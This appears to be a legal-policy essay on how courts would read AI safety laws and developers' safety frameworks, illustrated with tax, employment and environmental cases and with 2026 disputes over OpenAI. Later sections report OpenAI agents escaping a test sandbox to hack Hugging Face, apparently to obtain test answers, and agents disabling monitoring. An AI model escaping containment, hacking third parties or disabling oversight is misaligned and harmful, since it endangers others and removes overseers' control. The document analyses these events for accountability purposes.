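In 2011 the UK Supreme Court applied the approach to investors who had bought software, mostly with loans that went round in a circle. Tax Journal's *Tower MCashback Mawson revisited* recounts that the tax tribunal had allowed them relief on only 25% of the price, and two higher courts then allowed all of it. The Supreme Court restored the 25% limit because the rest of the money had not really been spent on software. A court applying a statute about spending, or testing, may therefore count only the part that was genuine.

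Employment cases are closer to the AI laws, because the stronger party writes the document that a court later compares with practice. In *Autoclenz v Belcher* (2011), car cleaners had signed contracts that called them self-employed and let them refuse work or send a substitute. In practice, the company expected them to turn up and do the work themselves. The UK Supreme Court set the written terms aside, partly because the cleaners had little power to negotiate them. It held that the cleaners were entitled to the minimum wage and paid holidays.

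In *Uber v Aslam* (2021), Uber's documents described it as a booking agent for independent drivers. The Supreme Court held that the contract should not be the starting point, because the statute exists to protect people whose employers can dictate such documents. The court looked at conduct instead and found that Uber set the fares, imposed the terms, and penalised drivers who declined too many trips.

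These rulings apply imperfectly to frameworks. Uber wrote its contract to escape a statutory duty, while a framework creates part of the duty that the state wants to enforce. If a court set the framework aside, it would also set aside the developer's promise. The employment cases would help the state most against a misleading label, for example if a framework defined "expert" as anyone a manager had assigned to test the model.

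In case C-340/21 (2023), the EU's Court of Justice considered a claim arising from a 2019 hack of Bulgaria's tax agency. The hackers had published data about more than six million people, and one of those people sued because she feared that criminals would misuse her data. The General Data Protection Regulation requires an organisation that controls personal data to protect it with "appropriate" measures, so having a security policy is not enough.

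The court held that the breach did not by itself prove that the agency's measures were inappropriate, but that the agency had to prove they were appropriate. The national court had to examine both the content of the measures and how the agency had carried them out. An expert report would be neither always necessary nor always sufficient. On this approach, the theft of a model would not be enough to hold its developer liable, but the developer would need more than a written policy to defend itself.

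### Cases in which courts stopped at the procedure

American environmental law shows that a court can enforce a process duty without judging the merits of the resulting decision. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to prepare a "detailed statement" before major actions that significantly affect the environment. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley* (1989), the Forest Service had studied a proposed ski resort in Washington State and decided to allow it. An appeals court held that the agency also needed a complete plan to reduce the harm to wildlife. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the Act allows an agency to make an unwise decision as long as it is an informed one. The agency would not have violated the Act by approving the resort even if the area would have lost its entire mule deer herd.

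The Court said that an agency's statement had to discuss possible ways to reduce the harm in enough detail to show that the agency had considered the consequences fairly. But the agency had no duty to adopt any of those measures.

In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah, after writing a report of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found too little in the report about the extra drilling and refining that the railway would bring. All eight participating justices voted to reverse. The majority held that courts should give agencies substantial deference about what to cover and in how much detail, and that a flaw in a report does not necessarily justify cancelling the project.

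Much of this reasoning depends on who made the decision, which limits how far a developer can borrow it. Congress had given the board the job of approving railways, and courts generally defer to an agency's judgment within its own field. No legislature has given a developer public authority to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. The challengers in both cases also complained about the quality of work the agencies had done, whereas the untrained staff in the two-hour test did not do what the framework promised.

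Courts have also enforced the same Act against an agency that complied only on paper. The Act requires the environmental statement to "accompany" a proposal through the agency's review. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission told its hearing boards that the statement had to be in the file, but that they need not consider it unless somebody objected. In *Calvert Cliffs* (1971), a federal appeals court held that "accompany" meant officials had to consider the statement, not just file it, since otherwise there would be little reason to write it.

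### Evaluative words and purpose clauses

Much of the difference between the Bulgarian case and the American ones comes from whether the duty includes an evaluative word, such as "appropriate", "adequate" or "reasonable". A court applying such a word has to judge quality. Under the environmental Act, which uses the word "detailed", a court can only ask how much information the document contains.

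New York's framework duty uses similar wording, requiring a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each risk. By analogy with *Robertson*, a court could require a reasonably complete description without asking whether the measures would work. The EU's duties to evaluate models with state-of-the-art methods and to provide "adequate" cybersecurity are closer to the data protection rule. The Court of Justice might also put the burden of proof on the provider, though this is less certain because the data protection rules expressly require organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance.

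In *Ramsay* and *Uber*, the courts decided from the facts whether a loss was real and whether a driver was a worker, without relying on evaluative words. A state therefore needs an evaluative word to complain that a test was poor, but not to complain that no real test took place.

Purpose clauses help less than one might expect. The environmental Act opens with sweeping goals for the relationship between people and nature, and in *Robertson* the Supreme Court treated these as aims that the procedures serve, without making them duties in their own right. A purpose clause does help a judge choose between two meanings that the words allow. SB 53's instruction on liberal construction goes a little further, because it tells courts what to do with the statute's purposes. (How to draft a stronger clause is a separate question.)

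A statute may also have several purposes that conflict. The AI Act is meant to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but also to improve the internal market and support innovation. A provider could argue that a burdensome reading of "state-of-the-art" defeats the last two. This is a practical form of Manning's objection to policy context, because the judge has to decide which purpose matters most in a particular clause.

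### Fair notice and ambiguous penalties

A court may accept the state's reading of a duty and still refuse to impose a penalty. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the company had used an extra distillation step when it disposed of toxic chemicals. The federal environmental agency read its rules as forbidding this and fined the company $25,000. An appeals court accepted that reading as permissible but cancelled the fine, because the rules were so unclear that a careful reader could not have predicted the agency's reading. This doctrine of fair notice comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. It would matter most in the third row of the table, where a developer could say it had no warning that "test" meant more than two hours.

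The obvious weakness in the developer's argument is that the developer wrote the word itself. General Electric had to guess what a regulator meant, but a developer can make its framework as precise as it likes. A court may also be unsympathetic to a company that complains that its own promise was vague. The argument is stronger against words the legislature chose, such as "catastrophic risk" or "material".

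The rule of lenity requires courts to resolve any remaining ambiguity in a penal statute in the defendant's favour. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), a man had arranged the theft of an aeroplane and was prosecuted under a statute about stolen motor vehicles. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes of the US Supreme Court accepted that "vehicle" can include something that flies, but thought most people would picture something that runs on land. He wrote that a law that sends people to prison should give fair warning in ordinary language. A judge guided mainly by purpose might well have upheld the conviction, since stealing an aeroplane is at least as harmful as stealing a car.

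Lenity gives an AI developer only modest protection. The US Supreme Court applies it only if serious doubt remains after a judge has tried every other tool of interpretation. The penalties in the state AI laws are also civil, and the Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that courts tolerate more uncertainty in civil rules for businesses, because businesses can plan ahead, take legal advice and often ask the regulator what a rule means. If a legislature made it a crime to breach a framework, defendants would have a stronger argument about every unclear word in the statute.

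### What the legislature removed

A developer's best evidence for reading a duty narrowly may be the clauses that the legislature deleted. New York removed its duty to implement safeguards and its ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, and California's Legislature dropped a proposal for outside audits from SB 53. A developer could argue that a judge who reads "testing" as "adequate testing" is restoring a requirement that the legislature took out.

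Courts take seriously the argument that a law should not be read to include a provision dropped from an earlier draft. In *Majewski v. Broadalbin-Perth* (1998), New York's highest court held that a new law on workplace injuries did not apply to lawsuits that had already begun, noting that an earlier draft would have covered them and that the enacted version omitted those words. In *Wilson v. City of Laguna Beach* (1992), a California appeals court considered the rejection of a specific provision during a bill's passage to be most persuasive evidence that the final law does not contain it.

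How a clause was dropped affects how strongly its absence shows what the Legislature intended. California's Supreme Court has said that bills that never passed have little value as evidence of legislative intent. The Legislature passed SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it, and SB 53 was a new bill in a later session. The duty of care in SB 1047 is therefore weaker evidence about SB 53 than the audit clause, which legislators removed from SB 53 itself.

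Many textualists refuse to consult drafts and committee reports, because the legislature did not enact them. A strict textualist would have to ignore California's missing audit clause, even though Manning's argument about compromises seems to favour the developer. In New York, however, Governor Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, with the stricter duties in it, before the legislature amended it. Textualists generally accept comparisons between an enacted law and its replacement, so both kinds of judge could use New York's deletions.

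Purposivists reply that judges can respect a bargain without making it meaningless. The legislators who gave up the safeguards duty kept the duty to follow a framework, presumably because they believed it would do something. Reading "test" to exclude a useless exercise gives effect to the duty they kept, while requiring the developer to make its model safe would restore the duty they gave up. The deletion can also be ambiguous. Legislators may drop a clause because they oppose it, because they think another law covers the subject, or because the governor will not sign the bill with it.

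They also dispute textualists' claim to understand compromises better. In his lecture *Statutes*, federal appeals judge Katzmann (2012) argues that courts pay too little attention to how Congress works and signals its meaning. Brannon describes a related argument by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, that committee reports help legislators reach agreement, and that some might not have agreed if they had known courts would ignore the reports.

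The purposivist reply succeeds against a developer that ran an empty test, but it weakens as the state asks for more. A court that required testers who could recognise a dangerous answer would still be interpreting the word "test", but one that required four weeks of work by two outside teams would be writing the standard the legislature declined to write.

### Which method California, New York and EU courts use

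The US Supreme Court's textualism matters less here than its prominence suggests, because state courts have the final word on what state statutes mean. A federal court hearing a case under SB 53 must follow the California Supreme Court's reading if there is one.

New York's courts begin with the text, which they call the clearest indicator of what the legislature intended. They do use drafts, sponsors' statements and the governor's papers, as in *Majewski*, but mainly when the text is unclear. Given the deletions, a New York judge would find it easier to hold a developer to detailed promises in its own framework than to read a general standard of adequacy into the RAISE Act.

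The EU's Court of Justice relies on a law's purpose more openly than the other two. It considers a provision's wording, its context and the law's aims. It also compares the official language versions, which have equal authority, so an argument about a single English word is unlikely to decide a case. The court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine that the Commission imposes on a provider of general-purpose AI models. Much as in the US, judges may not contradict clear wording, and penalties must have a clear enough legal basis. But the court expects large companies to take professional advice about what a rule means.

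California's courts also start with a statute's words. If the words have more than one reasonable meaning, the courts consider the statute's history and purpose and choose the reading that best carries out the Legislature's intent. In *People ex rel. Lungren v. Superior Court* (1996), the Attorney General sought civil penalties from manufacturers whose taps leached lead. The law prohibited discharging certain chemicals into a "source of drinking water". The manufacturers said that this meant rivers and reservoirs, and asked for a strict reading because the law imposed penalties. The California Supreme Court held that the phrase could include a household tap. It added that courts usually read criminal statutes strictly but give a broad reading to civil statutes that protect the public.

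California's Attorney General could cite that precedent and SB 53's instruction to construe the act liberally, and would have a reasonable chance of persuading a judge that two hours of work by untrained staff was not "testing". The judge would still have to consider the missing audit clause, but the good-faith exception would not help the developer because it covers only statements. No court has yet interpreted the duty to comply with a framework, though one may do so in the dispute over OpenAI's framework.

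## The first disputes under California law

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53's duty to comply with a framework took effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, soon claimed that the company had left out safeguards that its own framework required. Nine months later, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, under laws much older than SB 53.

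### The missing safeguards

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous capabilities by level, such as High and Critical, and attaches safeguards to each level. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes it as the first launch the company treated as High in cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. It applied the label because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so the company could not rule it out.

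*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI released the model without these safeguards.

The system card gives the allegation some support. The cybersecurity safeguards it describes include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring conversations, acting against suspicious accounts and checking the identity of people who often use risky functions. OpenAI wrote that the safeguards' main focus at launch was to disrupt "threat actors", meaning human attackers. Most of these safeguards would not reveal a model working against its own developer.

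OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown that ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts had confirmed this. But it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the system card included a statement to clarify it.

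Critics were not persuaded. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that he did not find the documents ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own.

The claim remains an allegation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

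### Text and purpose in OpenAI's framework

If the framework requires the safeguards for high cybersecurity risk, as Nolan describes it, a textualist judge would probably find a breach. The judge would first check whether other passages in the framework connect these safeguards to autonomy, because context can limit a general sentence. If none do, OpenAI's reading adds a condition that has no basis in the text.

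A purposive judge would take OpenAI's reading more seriously. A model that can work for only a few minutes without a person has little opportunity to sabotage research, so it makes some sense to reserve these safeguards for more autonomous models. But OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, then treated long-range autonomy as absent because proxy tests had not demonstrated it. If the framework exists to manage severe risks that are hard to measure, OpenAI should have been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity.

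The test results are mixed. OpenAI reported that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy and operational consistency". The model passed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. But Irregular, an outside security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a separate test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks. Without an agreed measure of autonomy, neither result can settle how much the model had.

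Another outside group, Apollo Research, found that the model rarely acted deceptively but was better at sabotage than earlier models. Apollo noted that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model's inability to do harm. OpenAI's argument for omitting the safeguards relied on such an inability, because it depended on the model being unable to work alone for long.

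The duty's text and purpose therefore both support the Midas Project's position, though the text supports it more clearly. This is unusual, because reading a safety duty for its purpose normally makes it stricter.

### Who should pay for an ambiguous promise

Under California's Civil Code, courts should resolve any remaining uncertainty in a contract against the party that caused it. A framework is not a contract with the state, so a court could apply that rule only by analogy, but the reason for the rule fits well. OpenAI chose the words, knew what models it was about to release, and could have removed the doubt with one sentence, while the public could do nothing about it.

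If courts resolved every doubt against the developer, its lawyers would have another reason to replace definite promises with wording that leaves the decision to the company. SB 53 makes the penalty depend on the severity of the violation, so a court could reduce this effect by adopting the stricter reading but imposing a small penalty. It could do so if the developer's own reading was reasonable and the developer had actually relied on it before release. Minutes showing that OpenAI's safety advisers applied the autonomy condition months earlier would be good evidence of that reliance. If the minutes showed instead that the advisers first assumed the safeguards applied and then looked for a way to avoid a delay, the court would have good reason to impose a much larger penalty.

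OpenAI's statement on the day of release clarified its framework only if it explained what the words already meant. One test is whether it removed something the old text required. On Nolan's description of the framework, it did, which would make the statement an amendment. SB 53 allows amendments, but a sentence in a system card probably does not meet its requirement to publish the changed framework with a justification.

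By release day, a developer knows which safeguards it has omitted, so if it could redefine its promises then, it could make almost any release comply. A better rule would accept a clarification only if the developer had published it before learning how the model performed. Still, OpenAI's openness had some value, because outsiders could identify the disagreement within days by comparing two public documents.

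Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. If he is right, OpenAI could have avoided any breach by editing its framework before the launch, without making the model any safer.

### The Hugging Face attack as a test of SB 53

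In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to their test. OpenAI has acknowledged the attack. The incident shows that a developer's own models can defeat its controls, but it involved later models than GPT-5.3-Codex, so it does not settle who was right about that model.

SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report its models' sandbox escape. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

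The first reason rules out three of the four kinds of reportable incident. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected any other customer-facing models, datasets or applications.

The second reason is weaker, because the exclusion applies only to the remaining kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The exclusion covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure how well models could hack, which is not obviously a test of whether they would deceive OpenAI. KQED also points out that nobody had told the models to leave the test environment.

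The state would still have to show that the agents used "deceptive techniques" against OpenAI and that the incident demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The first requirement is in doubt because breaking through a barrier is different from misleading the people who guard it. The attack therefore probably fell outside the reporting duty, but the question was closer than the news coverage suggested.

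A later episode looks more like the kind of deception SB 53 describes. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that in early October OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did this by misleading the company, outside a test designed to provoke it, the condition about catastrophic risk would be the only one left to meet. SB 53's public-records exemption makes it hard for outsiders to check whether OpenAI filed a report.

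Reporting is only one of the duties in SB 53. A framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI's framework promised a secure test environment or continuous monitoring as protection against catastrophic risk, and the company did not provide it, the state could allege that OpenAI broke its duty to comply with its framework, and would not need to prove any injury.

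### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, to stop models from getting around internal security controls.

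OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as model behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise" that party's confidential data. The word "could" improves on SB 53, because a near miss would count and the state would not have to wait for an injury. The definition also does not depend on what the model intended.

However, the word "and" makes the definition narrow. The attack on Hugging Face would count, because the agents got past another company's security and reached its customers' data. A case that OpenAI disclosed a day before it admitted its part in that attack might not count. According to KQED, a model still in development had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. A developer would have to watch for such an escape only if the model could have exposed somebody's confidential information. An agent that took control of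 OpenAI's own systems would fall outside the definition, since OpenAI is not a third party, though the proposed cybersecurity duty might cover it.

A clause covering any unauthorised bypass of a control that the framework relies on would apply to all three cases, if the framework named those controls. It would produce more reports of minor events, but a regulator could learn of a weakness before a model used it against somebody else.

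*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems. He thinks expensive monitoring duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, although he accepts that they may also be necessary. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it told Governor Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". The Legislature could largely meet this objection by applying the new duties only to large developers, as it already does with the duty to have a framework.

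Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that the law was strong but that he did not consider the work finished.

### What California alleges against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November he filed *People v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on removing public nuisances.

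Neither the caption nor the opening allegations mention SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* likewise describes only two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 could still come into the case indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, and a plaintiff can usually prove one by showing that the company broke another law.

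The state alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public when it gave assurances that:

- it had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products;
- it monitored its models robustly;
- it tested them in environments secure enough to prevent them from breaking out;
- it kept its experimental testing under strict control and constant oversight.

The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it did not learn that it had lost control until days after the attack, when Hugging Face told it what had happened.

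These allegations do not depend on what anyone at OpenAI believed. If nobody noticed escaped agents for days, a claim of constant oversight was wrong. OpenAI has conceded part of this. According to NPR, it admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. The state may find it harder to show that the assurances were specific. "Robust" monitoring is vague enough for a company to defend as an opinion, but a court can check a claim of "constant" monitoring against the logs.

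The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. If the state means policies in OpenAI's published framework, the same facts could support a claim under SB 53. SB 53 does not make unpublished security rules binding, but those rules could still be evidence of the precautions OpenAI considered necessary.

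Another allegation is that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from its models during experiments. KQED explains that OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so that it could measure how well the models could hack. A test with the filters on might have missed a dangerous ability, so removing them may be less serious than it sounds. A court would do better to ask whether OpenAI made the test environment secure enough to make up for the missing filters.

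### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI objected that every major laboratory has the same problem. It also told the Associated Press that it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals.

A court can find that a whole industry has been careless, so the comparison with other laboratories is not a complete defence. It is still relevant to whether safer testing was feasible. If every laboratory's test environment fails against these models, OpenAI can argue that nobody knew how to build a secure one. The state could reply that a developer without a secure environment can postpone the test.

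The two sides also disagree about the scale of the problem. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to investigators. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported the 80 cases itself and that they are not confirmed cyberattacks. Myrow reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* that OpenAI said it had not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state disagrees, citing an agent that hacked into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June. The undisclosed incidents would matter most to the deception claim if OpenAI had implied that its list of 27 was complete.

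California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the Attorney General's office several times. The lawsuit may settle this disagreement even without a verdict. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side can demand evidence from the other, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident. Such demands matter because SB 53 imposes no general duty to keep test logs or internal messages.

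### What the older laws add

The general laws reach conduct that SB 53 leaves alone, and they let a court order a company to change it.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading statements | Only about catastrophic risk or the framework | Any business statement likely to deceive the public | Not necessary to the claim |
| Unsafe testing when the developer broke no promise | Not covered | Possibly covered as an "unfair" practice | Covered if the interference with public rights is substantial and unreasonable |
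| Effect of an honest mistake | Excuses a false statement if it was also reasonable | No general excuse | No general excuse, though knowledge of the danger can matter |
| Main remedies | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation | Court orders, restitution, penalty of up to $2,500 per violation | Court order to remove the danger |

The state would not have to link OpenAI's statements to a catastrophic risk. It could ask a judge to require secure test environments and better monitoring, whereas the penalty clause in SB 53 allows only fines. Xinhua reports that the state also wants restitution and any profits that OpenAI made from the alleged violations.

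The fines could vary widely depending on how a court counted violations. If it counted one violation for each of 80 incidents and fined both defendants $2,500 per violation, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it counted each of 100,000 views of a misleading web page as a violation, one defendant could owe up to $250 million.

The nuisance claim comes close to the substantive standard that California's governor vetoed in 2024. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that unsafe testing has too little value to society to justify the damage it could cause to companies, public bodies and internet users. This argument calls for a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, and OpenAI could lose on the claim even if it had followed its framework perfectly.

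Courts have applied nuisance law to dangerous products before. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. They had to help pay to make houses built before 1951 safe. The state can show that OpenAI knew of the danger more easily than in most cases, because the company has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) notes that OpenAI described the July attack as a "warning shot".

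Lead paint, however, stays on a wall until somebody removes it, while OpenAI can argue that its new safeguards have already dealt with the hazard. To win an order to prevent future harm, the state will need evidence that the danger persists. The complaint describes similar attacks that OpenAI and others have discovered since July, but those that took place earlier, such as the June attack on the Australian portal, are weak evidence about the new safeguards. The safeguards may not help the state prove fault, because California generally doesn't allow later precautions as evidence of negligence or other culpable conduct. Warnings that OpenAI received before the attack would be more useful for that purpose.

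OpenAI could also argue that the Legislature chose frontier developers' duties in SB 53, so a judge should not create stricter ones. But SB 53 expressly preserves duties under other laws. The law also did not require a report of the July attack, but that does not mean the Legislature permitted the conduct that led to it. No court had ruled on these questions when IBTimes UK described the case in November.

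### The suit against five developers

Four nonprofit groups, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, filed a broader case in the same court that month against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* alleges that the companies have "no realistic plan to prevent the continued harm caused by their technology" and do not know how to control their systems reliably. The groups seek only a court order, because private plaintiffs cannot collect civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law.

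Unlike the Attorney General, the nonprofits are private plaintiffs, so they can sue only if they lost money or property through the unfair practice. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organisations to show in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), when it held that staff time spent responding to a threat to an organisation's existing mission can count as a loss, though time spent on the lawsuit itself cannot. A judge might also decline to decide how a whole industry should develop AI, since California courts sometimes leave complex economic policy to legislators and regulators.

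Much of the nonprofits' evidence comes from the companies' own warnings. The Irreplaceable Education Fund complaint cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who estimated about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. The Attorney General relies mainly on OpenAI's reassurances, so a cautious lawyer who read both complaints might advise a developer to publish neither warnings nor reassurances. A legislature could bar the use of sincere public warnings as evidence of fault, but the state would then lose its simplest proof that a company knew about a danger.

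## Evidence from other fields on whether required processes work

A verdict in the California cases may settle what OpenAI's statements and promises meant, but it will not show whether keeping such promises makes a model safer. Other industries have been subject to required plans, inspections and audits for decades, and researchers have measured injuries and pollution under these requirements.

### Plans for toxic chemicals

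In the 1990s, 14 American states adopted laws that made manufacturers review their processes and plan how to reduce the risks from toxic chemicals. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective*, used several years of data to compare plants that were subject to these laws with plants that were not, just over 31,000 in all. The plants subject to the laws reduced their toxic releases more than the others did, and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. Coglianese has since put the extra reduction at nearly 30% and noted that it disappeared after about six years.

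The effect may have faded because plants found the cheap improvements while preparing their first plan and found little in later ones. Managers may also have stopped taking the exercise seriously, or plants in other states may have caught up. The explanation matters to a drafter because a stricter review of later plans would help only if managers were no longer taking them seriously.

The study's main weakness is that states chose whether to pass the laws. A state that requires companies to plan probably also has more diligent inspectors and more voters who care about pollution, and either could have reduced releases without any plan. The outcome measure was also crude, because counting total pounds treats a pound of a mild solvent the same as a pound of something far more poisonous.

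Plants also reported their own releases, so Bennear checked whether those under the laws had begun to report fewer chemicals, which could make them look cleaner than they were. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which examines the same kind of planning programme, adds that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the figures. The number of incidents that developers report under SB 53 will be hard to interpret for the same reason, since a rise might mean that models had become more dangerous or that developers had become more candid.

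Coglianese and Nash (2005), in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, thought planning duties and similar measures could do some good, but not enough, or not reliably enough, to be the main way of protecting the environment.

### Random inspections of workplaces

It is hard to tell whether safety inspections work. Inspectors often visit a workplace because somebody has just been hurt there, so inspected workplaces look more dangerous than others. Injury rates also tend to fall back after a sudden rise even without an inspection, which can make a useless visit look effective.

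California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, avoided both problems between 1996 and 2006 by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect at random. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces the agency had not inspected. Injuries fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26% more. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true reductions could plausibly have been as small as 2% and 8%. They found no sign that inspections reduced jobs or sales or put firms out of business.

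The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers must keep. Describing the research to a congressional subcommittee, Levine (2012) explained that inspectors often find incomplete logs and order the employer to keep better ones, so an inspection can appear to cause injuries. In the late 1980s the federal agency fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records, and the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled. Levine also said there was evidence that the benefits of an inspection lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

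He called the study a randomised trial, the "gold standard" for such research. The US Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its random sample, so they built a comparison group from firms of similar size in the same industry and region. Some of those firms might have been on the list but not inspected, because inspectors had some discretion. The department's assessment is more accurate, though the department accepted that the two groups had similar injury trends beforehand and that inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement.

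The same team later studied a true lottery, which the federal agency had used to choose among workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Among the 13,251 workplaces in the sample, those selected had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years, according to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures. That estimate just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.07). It probably understates the effect of a visit, since inspectors never reached about a fifth of the selected workplaces and did visit about a quarter of the others. Even so, the benefit looks much smaller than the Californian figures suggested.

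Neither study isolates the effect of process duties, because inspectors also enforce rules about guards, ladders and other equipment. A 2012 RAND study by Mendeloff and colleagues comes closer. California requires every employer to have a written injury-prevention programme. When inspectors cited an employer only for lacking the document, the researchers found no clear improvement in safety. When inspectors looked further and cited an employer for failing to train workers or to find and correct hazards, injuries fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Inspectors decided where to look further, so part of that fall may have had other causes.

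### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best experiment on required audits comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, its most polluting plants have had to hire an outside auditor to visit three times a year, measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The rules appeared strict: auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

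Hardly anybody believed the audit reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so auditors were presumably inventing some of their readings. The regulator barely looked at the results. Industry asked a court to abolish the scheme, arguing that the regulator never followed up.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They made four changes:

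- they assigned each plant an auditor at random;
- they paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund;
- they sent engineers, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the readings;
- in the second year, they paid accurate auditors more (52,500 rupees) and the least accurate less (35,000).

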